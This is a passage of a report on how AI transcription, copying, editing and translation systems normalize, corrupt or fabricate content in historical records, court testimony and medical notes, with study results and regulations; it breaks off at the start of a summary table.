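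Correcting the transcript afterwards with a language model made Levchenko's results worse. *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (2026) reports that this also worsened the results of every software combination it tested. In one case, the model changed the correct Latin word "possessores" to its Spanish equivalent, "poseedores". The paper suggests that measures of meaning and readability might assess such correction more fairly. They would be fairer for a popular edition but would no longer count modernized spelling as an error.

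People who search an archive have different needs from those who quote it. *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents* (2026) favours "linguistic accuracy over fully diplomatic transcription", which would reproduce the source exactly. The organizers want readers to be able to find words that OCR has garbled. A system that ranks well in the competition may therefore suit a search index but not a certified copy. An archive could keep both versions and use the corrected one only for search.

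### Handwritten records

Reading medieval handwriting requires some guessing. In *Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked on the Latin rolls of English royal courts from 1272 to 1461. The scribes abbreviated about half the words by leaving out letters. They wrote "i", "n" and "m" as one, two and three short strokes, so a reader often can't tell them apart without knowing the language. A trained reader may need five minutes for a single line.

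The team transcribed 4,029 lines by hand and used most of them to train a recognizer, which got 79% of the words right. Adding a simple model of which letter sequences are likely raised this to 82%, and having Gemini 3 Pro correct the result raised it to 88%. But the reference transcripts spell out the abbreviations, so the scores measure whether a system found the intended word, not whether it reproduced what the scribe wrote. The scribes' Latin was also imperfect, and a system with better Latin might correct their mistakes.

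Zhang and colleagues also trained TrOCR, a recognizer that relies more on expected word patterns. It got about as many words right as their first recognizer but had worse character accuracy, which they attribute to its "over-willingness to guess". When TrOCR was wrong, it tended to produce a word far from the right one, whereas a reader could often work out the correct word from the first recognizer's near misses. The first recognizer's less fluent output is therefore better for a user who intends to check the text.

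The transcripts used in training affect how much a system adds. Editors of medieval texts often write out a name where the scribe put only an initial, and a recognizer trained on their editions learns to do the same. Kovács and Luger (2026), in *Reading the Registers of Honorius III without Manual Line Transcription*, trained one version of their system on transcripts that kept the initials in a thirteenth-century pope's registers. On the 31 test lines with such initials, a small sample, the word error rate fell from 13.3% to 9.2% when measured against the manuscript and rose by only 0.3 points when measured against the edited text.

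Normalization can also add false information about people. *Pre-Editorial Normalization for Automatically Transcribed Medieval Manuscripts in Old French and Latin* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Bottaioli and others on birth certificates. In that study, models trained to transcribe and standardize middle names in one step sometimes invented a middle name for a person who had none. An official who relied on such a transcript might fail to match the person to their other records.

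General-purpose models have quickly improved at reading later English handwriting. According to *Gemini as Transcriber?*, written by a documentary editor, one team found word errors of 11% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4% with Gemini 3 Pro on the same eighteenth- and nineteenth-century documents. *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly* reports that Gemini 3 Pro's word error rate on this 10,000-word collection was 4.42% when every difference counted and 1.33% when the team ignored capitalization and punctuation.

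About 70% of the word errors therefore involved only capitals or punctuation. *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it's a Bitter Lesson* prints the prompt, which told the model to keep the original capitals, punctuation and spelling errors. The team also calculated an error rate that ignores capitals and punctuation, because these are often ambiguous in old documents and seldom change the meaning. That is reasonable for a historian reading letters, but a lawyer interpreting a will might care about a comma. The rates don't show whether the model misread the capitals and punctuation or modernized them.

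AI systems sometimes invent text when they can't read the handwriting. In *CHURRO* (2025), researchers checked 50 transcriptions that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model without special training had produced from historical pages. They found major fabrications in 36% and attribute these to text the model could not reliably recognize.

### Copying repetitive text

Even when a language model copies digital text, with no blurred image or muffled sound to misread, it can tidy the wording, or lose its place and skip or repeat a passage. Both are defects in a verbatim record, but they have different remedies. For instance, software that restricts the model to words from the source would block a synonym but might still let it skip a line.

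Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, asked five leading models to reproduce strings made of only two symbols. The models were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-plus. To make highly repetitive strings, the team started with one symbol and repeatedly wrote the string twice with a random symbol in between. For example, "0" might become "010" and then "0100010". The finished strings had between 128 and 4,095 symbols, well within the length these models accept.

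In a second task, closer to office work, the models had to convert a list of 200 to 500 measurements, such as readings from a swinging pendulum, into a list in the programming language Python. Each series repeated every two to ten numbers. The scoring ignored formatting, but the whole copy failed if a single symbol or number was wrong or out of order.

All five models failed on a substantial share of the inputs, and their accuracy on longer inputs often fell well below 50%. The researchers ran Gemini with a low reasoning setting and turned reasoning off for DeepSeek and Qwen, so these models might do better with more computation. A model that can run programs could copy the string with one line of code.

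In a further test of three of the models, Wen and colleagues found that repetition made copying harder. They repeated a block of four to ten letters until the string reached 1,000 letters, then changed some letters at random. The more blocks they left intact, the less often the models copied the string correctly, although a regular pattern is easier for a person to remember.

The researchers explain this by contrasting two ways to copy. A copier can go by position, looking up the 50th symbol in the source to write the 50th symbol of the copy. Or it can go by context, searching the source for the last few symbols it wrote and writing whatever follows them. Context works well for ordinary prose, because a run of several words seldom occurs twice. In a repetitive string, the same few symbols appear in many places, so the copier may continue from the wrong one.

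Suppose a witness uses the same long sentence to answer two questions, the second eighteen questions after the first. A model that has just copied the first answer might match it to the second and continue from there. The copy would read smoothly but omit eighteen questions.

Copying by position is the safer method, but these models don't learn it easily. If the source has n symbols and b other symbols separate it from the copy, each copied symbol comes n + b places after its original. That distance changes with the length of the source, whereas the usual way of encoding position in language models favours fixed distances. Wen and colleagues proved that a one-layer network with this type of encoding can't copy every string of up to five symbols drawn from a two-symbol alphabet. Two layers are enough in principle, so large models could represent the position method, but the team believes that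 training leads them to mix position and context instead.

Experiments on small models support this. The researchers trained a small network to copy and found that some parts of it tracked the markers around the string, which give clues to position, while other parts matched local context. They then gave each symbol a row and a column number, so that a symbol and its copy share a column. After further training on copying, a 1.4-billion-parameter model with this change correctly copied 87% of the repetitive strings at the greatest length tested, while the same model with the usual encoding copied none. For the leading commercial models, the only evidence for the explanation is which inputs they failed to copy, and the researchers call it a conjecture.

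Some of the failures could also be normalization. If a long run of "abababab" contains one "a" out of place, a model might continue the pattern instead of copying the irregularity. A transcription system makes the same kind of change when it replaces "Thomsen" with "Thompson". An all-or-nothing score can't distinguish this error from a model losing its place in the string. Counting how many irregular symbols the models changed to fit the pattern, and how many copies had the wrong length, would help tell the two apart.

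Few records are as repetitive as these strings. The closest are tables of meter readings, bank statements and forms with the same answer on many lines. The test is weak evidence of how often a model would lose its place in ordinary testimony, but it does show that a model that can write a sophisticated legal argument may still be unable to copy a table.

### Copying long lists of numbers

*Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (Haque, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 open models on copying lists of 100, 300 or 500 numbers into a Python program. Each number had about 28 digits (for example, 56745205.12641613782888039275), and the program had to assign each one to its own variable. The score was the share of numbers that appeared in the output exactly as given, regardless of order or extra text.

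On average, the models reproduced 63% of the numbers from lists of 100, 16% from lists of 300 and 7% from lists of 500. At 100 numbers, 41% of the runs were perfect, but none of the 4,400 runs with longer lists were. The best model, gpt-oss-120b, copied every list of 100 perfectly but reproduced an average of 36% of the numbers from lists of 500.

Even a very accurate copier will seldom produce a long copy without mistakes. If it copies each item correctly with probability q, and errors are independent, the chance of a perfect copy of N items is

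q^N

With q = 0.999, a list of 100 is perfect about 90% of the time and a list of 500 about 61% of the time. A 10,000-word transcript would almost never be perfect. For a 90% chance of a perfect one, a system could make only about one error in 95,000 words. If q stayed constant, the average share of correct numbers would be the same at every list length. But that share fell steeply as the lists grew, so something else must have gone wrong with the longer ones.

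The software may have cut the output short. In the longest lists, the two strongest models never reproduced more than 271 and 259 of the 500 numbers, respectively, which looks like a limit on length. Haque and colleagues could not confirm this because they did not analyse the raw outputs. If a setting caused the cutoff, the test partly measured the models' configuration.

More than half of the runs with 500 numbers reproduced none of them. The model could have lost track of the task and written unrelated code, or it could have normalized the numbers by rounding each to ten decimal places, since the score counts a rounded number as missing. The researchers suggest that future tests extract the numbers from the code to distinguish missing values from reformatted ones.

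The task is more like copying account numbers or laboratory readings into a report than copying testimony. Grammar and meaning usually help a model copy a sentence, but they don't help it copy the next digit of a random number. A model that fails on such lists won't necessarily fail as often on prose. For example, the older open models that Elguendouze and colleagues trained to copy essays did far better.

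### Repeated editing

Official documents often go through several rounds of work that should leave most of the text unchanged, such as splitting a file by subject or converting it to another format. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested whether LLMs do this using DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that covers 52 kinds of work, including accounting, family history and music notation.

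Their method needs no human-made answer key. A model receives a real document and an instruction to edit it, such as splitting an accounting ledger into one file per category of expense. In a separate session, it receives a second instruction to merge the files back into one, in date order. If the model did both steps perfectly, the result would match the original. The researchers chained ten such pairs of edits, for 20 steps in total, with each step starting from the output of the previous one. The documents were at most a few thousand words long, and the model also received files on related topics that it did not need.

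A separate program for each type of document scores the result by extracting its contents and comparing them with the original. For a recipe, the ingredients and steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 grams lowers the score, but changing it to 0.2 kilograms doesn't.

| Model | Score after 2 steps | Score after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 |
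| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 |

By the end, the weighted scores of these three models had fallen by an average of 25%, and those of all 19 models tested had fallen by an average of 50%. A 25% drop doesn't mean that a quarter of the words had changed. Results varied greatly by type of document. Seventeen of the 19 models preserved Python code almost perfectly, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the researchers' 98% threshold in only 11 of the 52 fields.

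About 80% of the total loss came from single rounds in which the score fell by at least 10 points, while many other rounds left the document almost intact. By the last step, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had had at least one such drop. A clerk who checked the first few versions and found them perfect would therefore have little assurance that the next one was accurate. Weaker models mostly deleted content, whereas most of the loss in the strongest models came from content that was still present but wrong, which is harder for a reader to notice.

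Longer documents degraded more. After 20 steps, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000, which is shorter than many court transcripts. Giving it basic tools for reading, writing and running code lowered its score on the standard documents from 71.5 to 68.3. Laban and colleagues note that their tool setup was simple and a better one might help.

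Of these three tests, DELEGATE-52 is the least like copying a record, because the models had to transform the documents. Some of the loss came from doing that work badly. For example, converting a ledger to euros and back can introduce arithmetic errors, which are unrelated to tidying the text or losing one's place. The score therefore probably overstates the risk of a plain copy. It is also too lenient in one way, because the scoring is designed not to penalize changes that leave the meaning intact, so a model that corrected a misspelling might lose no points.

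The test is most relevant to offices that pass a document through a language model repeatedly, with each version based on the last. Once an error enters, the model treats it as part of the source in the next session because it has no original to compare it with. An office that needs a statement in several formats can keep errors from accumulating this way by producing every version from the original file.

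## Evidence on translated testimony

Two good translators given the same witness's answer will usually write different sentences, so a mismatch with a reference translation may be an error or just another reasonable choice. A reviewer therefore has to judge whether the translation keeps both what the witness said and how they said it, including the register (how formal or polite the speech is), hedges such as "I think", hesitations, ambiguities and contradictions.

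### One answer, translated and tidied

In an invented example, a lawyer asks a Spanish-speaking witness what happened after an argument, and the witness replies, "Pues, este, creo que se fue... se fueron como a las diez."

A word-for-word translation of the Spanish would begin "Well, this, I believe", because "este" literally means "this", though Spanish speakers also use it like the English "um". A faithful translation is "Well, um, I think he left... they left at about ten", while a tidied one is "They left at ten."

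The tidied version turns a guess into a statement and an approximate time into an exact one. It also hides the witness's switch from one person leaving to several, which a lawyer might want to ask about.

Even the faithful version adds the person's gender. "Se fue" can mean that a man or a woman left, but the translator had to write "he" or "she". Software often defaults to "he" in such cases, according to *Machine Translation* (Spulak, 2025), a guide for US courts published by the National Center for State Courts. An interpreter in the room can tell the court about the ambiguity and ask the witness to clarify.

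In the 1990s, the translation scholar Mona Baker used "normalization" for the tendency of texts translated by humans to conform to the typical patterns of the target language, sometimes exaggerating them. This may do no harm in a novel or a manual, but in testimony it can remove odd phrasing that may be the witness's own.

Language models also tend to correct non-standard wording when they translate it, according to *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025), which studies the translation of informal online writing. Some tests reward this. The paper describes a 2023 project that had GPT-4 clean up reference translations, on the assumption that a good system turns a messy sentence into a clean one. A system that kept the writer's mistakes in its translation would lose marks on that test.

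Models can also translate too literally. *Lost in Literalism* (2025) cites a German phrase that a model translated as "gain more quality of life", which is understandable but clumsy. A witness translated this way would sound stilted, so a court can't assume that software always makes people sound more fluent than they were.

### How style affects a witness's credibility

Experiments on mock jurors suggest that this kind of tidying changes how people judge a witness. The best-known began in 1974, when researchers recorded more than 150 hours of criminal trials in Durham County, North Carolina. In *The Power of Language*, Conley, O'Barr and Lind (1978) describe a style in the recordings that they named "powerless" speech, which combines frequent hedges, hesitations, polite forms such as "sir", intensifiers such as "very", and statements spoken with the rising tone of a question. Poor and less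 educated witnesses used it most, and women used it more than men.

The team had actors record two versions of a passage of real testimony in this style, one as originally spoken and one with most of these features removed. They recorded each version once with a woman as the witness and once with a man. The woman's "powerless" recording contained 73 hesitations and 22 hedges, while her "powerful" one contained 13 and 2. Each of 96 undergraduates heard one of the four recordings and rated the witness from −5 to +5.

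| Rating | Woman, powerful | Woman, powerless | Man, powerful | Man, powerless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing | 3.00 | 1.65 | 3.52 | 2.09 |
| Telling the truth | 3.70 | 1.88 | 4.24 | 2.86 |
| Competent | 2.61 | 0.85 | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Intelligent | 2.57 | −0.23 | 1.80 | 0.18 |
| Trustworthy | 3.04 | 1.65 | 3.48 | 2.00 |

The students rated the "powerful" version higher on every question. The differences were statistically significant at the 5% level, except the one for how convincing the woman was, which narrowly missed it. An interpreter or a program that deleted the hesitations and hedges would therefore probably have made this witness more believable.

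The two versions differed slightly in content, although Conley and colleagues say they contained exactly the same facts. In one of their examples, "it seems like it was about, uh, twenty minutes" became "Twenty minutes", which is a firmer claim. Some of the students may have responded sensibly to a witness who sounded more certain of the facts. That makes the experiment weaker evidence of prejudice against a way of speaking, but its result is still a good reason not to remove hedges from testimony.

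The students also gave their ratings individually, after hearing less than ten minutes of audio, whereas a real jury sees the witness and discusses the case. Because the researchers changed all the features together, the results don't show how much each one mattered.

### What court interpreters change

In *How faithfully do court interpreters render the style of non-English speaking witnesses' testimonies?*, Hale (2002) studied Spanish–English court proceedings and found that interpreters tended to render the content of answers accurately but constantly altered the style. Some of these changes helped the witness and others did harm. Software that smooths testimony would therefore replace human interpreters who also change it, though a program might make the same change in every case.

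Mock-juror experiments show that interpreters' changes can affect a witness's credibility. In *The impact of politeness in witness testimony* (Berk-Seligson, 2002), mock jurors' impressions of a Spanish-speaking witness changed when the interpreter altered how polite the testimony was in English. *Remaining impartial*, an Open University lesson for language students, summarizes a 1996 legal article that draws on a mock-juror experiment. Jurors thought better of witnesses when the interpreter added "sir" or "ma'am", or used more formal English than the witness's Spanish. They generally thought witnesses less intelligent or trustworthy when the interpreter put the testimony into the passive voice.

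In these experiments "sir" helped the witness, but Conley and colleagues counted it as part of the "powerless" style that hurt witnesses. Their recordings contained only three or four uses of "sir" among dozens of hesitations, so the hesitations may have outweighed any benefit from politeness. An interpreter or developer can't assume that every feature of this style hurts a witness.

The effect can extend to verdicts. *Well…ah…* describes an experiment in which mock jurors heard a prosecution witness testify either in English or in Spanish through an interpreter, with or without hedges and hesitations. When the testimony was interpreted, 47% of jurors convicted the defendant if the witness didn't hedge and hesitate, and 34% if he did. This difference varied with the jurors' dominant language. A translation program that removed the witness's hedges and hesitations would have helped the prosecution.

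*Mock jurors' perceptions of children testifying via a language interpreter* reports that even verbatim translation changed how adults perceived a 7-year-old and a 14-year-old in mock interviews. Some of the difference between interpreted and direct testimony would therefore remain even if translation software kept every hedge and altered nothing else.

Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Specialised Experts in Court*, show how to score style separately from content. Fifty professional interpreters worked remotely on a simulated Australian drug trial with a Mandarin-speaking defendant. Two raters then checked features such as fillers, hedges, swearing and politeness, and marked each one as accurate, partial or omitted/distorted. For example, if the defendant says "wo juede" ("I think"), the English must also express doubt to count as accurate. The raters agreed closely, so people can apply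 the scheme consistently. More experienced interpreters preserved the speaker's manner better, and results also depended on whether they interpreted while the speaker was talking or after each passage.

The scheme scores what a feature does in the conversation. This matters because Mandarin often expresses doubt or emphasis with particles that have no direct English equivalent, and a program that checked only for "I think" would miss them.

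### Tests that score polishing separately

Few tests of machine translation make this distinction. Züfle, Teleki and colleagues (2026) built one in *The Role of Disfluencies in Speech Translation*, using 80 passages of English telephone conversation chosen because the speakers often hesitated and corrected themselves. Human translators put each passage into Arabic, Chinese, Czech, French, German, Hindi, Italian and Spanish, keeping and marking the disfluencies. The researchers then tested several kinds of speech translation system, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both developers now have newer models.

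Each translation received two scores from 0 to 100, one for meaning and one for how well it kept the disfluencies. Nearly every system scored higher on meaning in nearly every language. The gap was largest for Canary, which translates audio without first transcribing it, so skipping the transcription step doesn't guarantee that a translation will keep the disfluencies.

Human annotators also marked 3,154 errors in the output of four systems and graded each as major or minor. About half were general translation errors, such as wrong wording or missing content, and 1,549 involved disfluencies. The systems left out the disfluency in 1,098 cases. In 446, they added a disfluency or replaced one with another kind, for example by turning a self-correction into a filler.

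Züfle and colleagues also added different kinds of disfluency to cleaned transcripts and measured how the translations changed. Fillers had no measurable effect on an automatic quality score, but false starts and self-corrections lowered it by three to four points. The researchers conclude that false starts account for most of the loss in quality. However, the scoring program was trained mainly on fluent translations, so it may also have given lower scores to systems that translated false starts faithfully.

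Telling a system to preserve disfluencies improved some models' translations and worsened others'. On a score that measures overlap with the human translations, Gemini's results rose in every language, while those of Llama, an open model, fell by up to 17 points in some. A court that gives this instruction would have to test its effect on the system and language it uses.

The team bases its case for preserving disfluencies partly on a smaller experiment, in which 18 people rated the emotions in the original English passages. Raters who read cleaned transcripts perceived stronger fear and sadness than those who read disfluent ones, and they agreed more about whether the speaker's feelings were positive or negative. If that carries over to testimony, a cleaned translation might lead jurors to agree more about feelings that are ambiguous in the recording. But the differences were small, and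 grouping the answers a second way showed more negative emotions in the disfluent text.

Other researchers treat the same features as noise. *Mind the Pause* finds that disfluencies in transcripts worsen machine translation and recommends removing them before translation, partly because synthetic voices read them badly. This recommendation is suitable for voice assistants but not for police interviews.

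Telephone conversations are only a rough substitute for testimony, because the speakers were not under oath or pressure. The speech tests also went from English into other languages, whereas an English-speaking court needs foreign-language testimony translated into English. The team could test translation into English only on written transcripts. The systems scored much higher on these, but results from written transcripts can't show how a system would handle a witness's speech.

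### Tests on legal and medical texts

Tests of legal translation mostly use written law, which contains no hesitations to lose. *Towards English* (2026) tested translation from English into Mizo, a language of northeast India, and compared the output with the choices of human translators. In 230 passages containing legal terms, the best-studied system had these errors:

| Error | Share of passages |
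|---|---|
| Kept an English term that the human translator had put into Mizo | 21.7% |
| Replaced a term that the human translator had kept in English, such as "affidavit" | 8.3% |
| Used a different Mizo equivalent | 3.0% |
| Left something out | 0.9% |

Replacing "affidavit" with a native word is close to what Baker meant by normalization, but the system more often left words untranslated. Untranslated words may therefore be a more common problem than polishing for a language with little training data.

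*TransLaw* (2025), which covers Hong Kong court judgments, has error codes for omissions, for reading too much into the source, and for changing the meaning through poor restructuring. A reviewer could use these codes to mark many harmful edits, but would have to record a missing "I think" under a general heading such as omission. The error totals therefore wouldn't show whether the system tends to make speakers sound more certain. This gap matters little for judgments, because their authors have already polished them.

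Spulak cites a 2021 study in which Google Translate's translations of hospital discharge instructions were 94% accurate for Spanish, 90% for Tagalog, 83% for Korean, 82% for Chinese, 68% for Farsi and 55% for Armenian. Software has improved since then, but these differences suggest that a system's accuracy in Spanish may not carry over to other languages. The study also tested only written instructions to patients, which are much tidier than patients' spoken descriptions of their symptoms.

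### Machine translation at court counters and in emergencies

Evidence from real use is less systematic, but it shows how several small errors combine. From about 2020 to 2026, at least 32 county courts in California used an app called CA Court Translator at counters, clerks' windows and self-help centers. It turned speech into text and translated the text. Legal-aid advocates obtained records of the conversations and compared the app's output with translations by qualified people in CRLA's *Language Access in California Courts* (2026), a letter to the state's Judicial Council. (CRLA is a legal-aid organization.)

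In one exchange, a Spanish speaker seems to have asked for the final document in a drunk-driving case, using the English abbreviation "DUI". The app wrote "DIU hay" and translated the sentence as "Yes, I have an IUD". DIU is the Spanish abbreviation for an intrauterine device, and "DIU hay" sounds much like the English letters D-U-I. The speech recognizer probably replaced the unexpected English term with Spanish words, and the translation step then correctly translated the wrong word. The app also dropped the speaker's "este", which the human translator rendered as "um".

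The speaker then explained that they were "en trámite de papeles", which the human translator rendered as "in the process of getting my papers", meaning immigration papers. The app wrote "in the process of paperwork". This is accurate word for word, but the clerk apparently thought the request was about a new court case and replied that there wasn't one.

In another exchange, someone typed "diguay", a phonetic spelling of "DUI", and the app left it unchanged. This showed the clerk that something was missing, but a visible error helps only if the reader follows it up. The clerk apparently didn't ask what the word meant and offered more time to produce a driver's license that the person couldn't get.

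The advocates want the courts to stop using the app and presumably chose clear failures, so these exchanges don't show how often it went wrong. But court staff had reported similar problems, saying that the app misheard people, picked up other voices, mistranslated legal terms and failed when users spoke non-standard Spanish.

*LLMs in the Real World* (Court, Downing and Elsner, 2026) describes an informal test at a US emergency call center whose software could translate text messages in 55 languages. Two victim advocates tried it in Arabic and Nepali, their native languages, and both had trouble. The software supported only Modern Standard Arabic, which people seldom use in text messages. It recognized Nepali only in its traditional script, although local speakers almost always text in Latin letters. The supplier had given the center no test results, and people texting were not told that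 a machine was translating their messages.

A hurried translation may later become evidence. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) considers AI transcription and translation of victims' statements to police. It warns that officers are unlikely to correct mistakes, because they won't remember the whole conversation and checking the text against a recording takes a long time. According to *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026), if software misreads an idiom or dialect phrase, the witness may later give evidence in court that conflicts with the written statement, and the defense can use the conflict to attack the witness's credibility.

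Asylum applicants face a similar risk, because officials compare what they say at different stages. Spulak cites a 2023 *Guardian* article by Johana Bhuiyan reporting that reliance on translation apps was jeopardizing some asylum applications. The apps of 2023 are a poor guide to how often current models make mistakes. But one altered detail can still create a contradiction, and an applicant who can't read the translation has little chance of finding the error.

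### Rules on machine translation

One of the clearest rules on machine translation applies to US health providers that receive federal funds. Under the regulation in the eCFR, the online code of federal rules, a qualified human translator must review a machine translation when the text is critical to a person's rights or benefits, when accuracy is essential, or when the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language. When a patient needs spoken interpretation, the provider must offer a qualified interpreter. The health department justified the review requirement by citing high error rates in published studies, according to Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for 'Critical Text'*, a trade-press report on the proposed rule.

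The department also expects interpreters to keep the "tone, sentiment, and emotional level" of what a person says, according to the law firm McDermott Will & Emery's summary, *HHS Letter Reiterates Expectations for Language Accessibility*. That standard would cover hedges and hesitations. The review rule for machine translation has no such wording, so a translator could approve a version as accurate even if it smooths out hedges and hesitations.

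In the California exchange, a reviewer who only compared "I have an IUD" with the app's Spanish transcript would miss the error, because the transcript was translated correctly. The reviewer would need the recording, or at least enough context to realize that the transcript was wrong.

For US state courts, Spulak's guidance is stricter but not binding. It advises courts never to use machine translation in the courtroom or for legal information, and to use it elsewhere only for simple matters such as directions and referrals. Courts may use software to draft translations of forms or court transcripts if a professional legal translator reviews them. The guidance also recommends telling people when a machine is translating, obtaining their consent for in-person conversations, and keeping the inputs and outputs so that someone can investigate a complaint.

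In August 2026, advocates asked California's Judicial Council to suspend automated translation in the courts, according to *Advocates call on CA Judicial Council to suspend automated translations* (2026) from LAFLA, a Los Angeles legal-aid group. Meanwhile, Ohio's Supreme Court has been considering changes to its interpreter rules that could allow AI, according to the American Translators Association's *Ohio Supreme Court Weighs Proposed Changes to Interpreter Services*.

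As part of the right to a fair trial, the European Convention on Human Rights entitles defendants to a free interpreter if they can't understand or speak the language of the court. The European Union's Directive 2010/64 extends interpretation to police questioning and adds a right to written translations of essential documents, such as the charges and the judgment. The directive requires both interpretation and translation to be good enough to safeguard the fairness of the proceedings. It sets no separate standard for machine translation, so a defendant who objected to a machine translation would have to argue that its quality fell short.

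### When there is no interpreter

The case for machine translation is strongest when the person would otherwise get no help. The letter published by CRLA describes an eviction case in Los Angeles in which a judicial officer refused to wait for a Spanish interpreter, and the tenant learned what had happened only after the hearing. In another example, a court asked a Cantonese speaker's lawyer to interpret, although the two had no language in common. The Spanish-speaking tenant might have learned from even a poor live translation that the judge was deciding whether to lock her out. Following Spulak's guidance on software would not have helped her if the court had still refused to wait.

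Court and colleagues object to comparing machine translation with no language access. US law already requires emergency services to provide language access, and the city they studied has human interpreters for voice calls. Press coverage ignored this when it praised the texting tool as an improvement on no access. In California, the advocates say, court staff often fail to use available telephone interpreters. Where that is true, a cheap app could make it easier for staff to keep doing without them.

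Software may also help courts make better use of the translators they have. A court in Orange County, California, adapted a commercial translation system to legal terms in Spanish and Vietnamese and hired certified translators to check its output. The State Justice Institute, which funds improvements in state courts, says this improved accuracy, cut costs and sped up cases. The account is promising, but the institute supports such projects, and the results are for translation with human review, which a person at a counter may not get.

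The direction of translation also matters. A tenant who receives a rough translation of a judge's words can ask a question or seek advice afterwards. But when software translates the tenant's words into English, the judge may rely on a sentence that the tenant never said and can't check. A court or police force that has no interpreter and must take a statement this way should at least keep the recording, so that an interpreter can translate the original before anyone uses the English version as evidence.

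## Audits and surveys of AI-written medical notes

A medical note is meant to be a summary, so auditors of AI-written notes have to separate the condensing doctors asked for from unwanted changes, such as a halved dose or a missing "not".

### How a consultation becomes a note

An AI scribe can introduce an error when it transcribes the consultation or when it drafts the note. Once a clinician saves the note to the patient's record, other staff may rely on it to write letters or plan treatment.

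Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and checked the 565 resulting notes for errors. In one consultation, the patient's name was inaudible, and a scribe called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug. In another, a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer to a question about allergies, and the scribe recorded an aspirin allergy, which might lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

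Other errors seem to replace rare words with common ones. One AI scribe changed "Cetraben", a skin moisturizer, to "cetirizine", a widely used antihistamine tablet. The speech recognizer may have mistranscribed the name, or the language model may have replaced it while drafting the note.

Some errors more likely came from the drafting step. One clinician proposed a thumb splint, then immediately corrected the mistake: "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". Two of the scribes recorded the thumb splint as the treatment given. A verbatim transcript would have kept both the mistake and the correction, but a note has to leave one out. In another consultation, a heart tracing that the patient still had to book was recorded as already done by staff.

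Two of the scribes also wrote up telephone consultations as if the doctor had examined the patient. During one call, the clinician said they would normally do an examination but couldn't. The scribe's note still had an examination section describing the patient's rash. Medical notes usually have such a section, so a model that has learned their typical form may fill it in even when there was no examination.

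Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, estimated how many transcript errors reach the note. They played 14 simulated consultations to five AI scribes. Four produced transcripts, which averaged 13.9 errors each that could have affected the note. About 20% of those errors, or two to three per note, appeared in the note. The notes averaged about 16 errors each, so most note errors probably arose during drafting. The comparison is rough because the researchers counted errors differently in notes and transcripts, and the average for notes includes the fifth scribe.

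The language model evidently repaired or ignored most of the transcription errors. Drug names were an exception, since many of the medication errors in the notes seemed to have started in the transcripts. The fifth scribe showed users an edited summary instead of a transcript, so a doctor who doubted a drug name in its note could not have checked it against the speech recognizer's output.

### Whisper in hospitals in 2024

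Concern about fabrication in medical records grew in October 2024, when the Associated Press reported on an AI scribe that the company Nabla had built on OpenAI's Whisper speech recognizer. Koenecke and colleagues had already found that Whisper sometimes invented sentences, and OpenAI had advised against using it in high-risk settings. More than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems were using Nabla's scribe.

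Nabla replied that it had adapted the software to medical language, knew that Whisper could fabricate text and was working on the problem. It added that no model was perfect and that clinicians had to edit and approve each note. But the company deleted the recordings to protect patients' data, so a clinician who suspected that a sentence was invented could check it only against memory.

The report showed that hospitals were using a system with a known fault, but not how often the fault appeared in Nabla's notes. Koenecke and colleagues had tested OpenAI's own service on research interviews, and a version adapted to medical speech may have behaved differently. Both Whisper and the commercial scribes have changed since, so the episode is weak evidence about current products.

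### Error counts and severity

Several research teams have since counted errors in the notes themselves. Biro et al (2025) had doctors in training read scripted consultations to two commercial AI scribes and check the 44 draft notes. They found 127 errors, an average of 2.9 per draft.

In *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025) gave seven AI scribes the same eight consultations, performed by actors. Four doctors graded each error from 1 (not relevant) to 5 (fatal). Omissions made up 84% of the errors. The rest were split almost equally between statements that contradicted the recording and fabrications, such as describing a non-smoker as a pipe smoker.

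The doctors gave an average grade of 4 or more to 19% of the fabrications and 18% of the factual errors, but only 5% of the omissions. Omissions still made up 60% of these severe errors because they were so common. A clinician who looked only for invented statements would therefore miss most of the severe errors.

Four of the seven scribes added a diagnosis that the clinician had not suggested, all in the same consultation about prostate symptoms. The diagnosis was typically benign prostatic hyperplasia, a common enlargement of the prostate. It may have been a reasonable guess, but a later reader would take it for the clinician's conclusion.

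Each scribe also produced notes of roughly the same length, whether the consultation lasted five minutes or eleven. Draper and colleagues infer that most of the products have a fixed target length. That would mean leaving more out of the notes for long consultations, although the team found no significant link between a note's length and its number of errors.

In Anderson and colleagues' test, 26% of the key clinical details were missing or wrong. There were on average three errors per consultation that could have caused moderate to severe harm. The only error that the reviewers considered potentially fatal came from the fifth scribe, a free product. A clinician treating pneumonia with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, planned to admit the patient and start a named antibiotic at once. The scribe wrote that admission should be considered and that antibiotics depended on confirming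 the infection. A scribe can therefore make a firm plan sound tentative, as well as remove doubt.

Those studies all used simulated consultations. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in which physicians checked drafts from their own clinics. Fox and colleagues report that accidental omissions were the most common concern, appearing in 18% of 356 notes.

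| Study | Notes | Main result | Omissions as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
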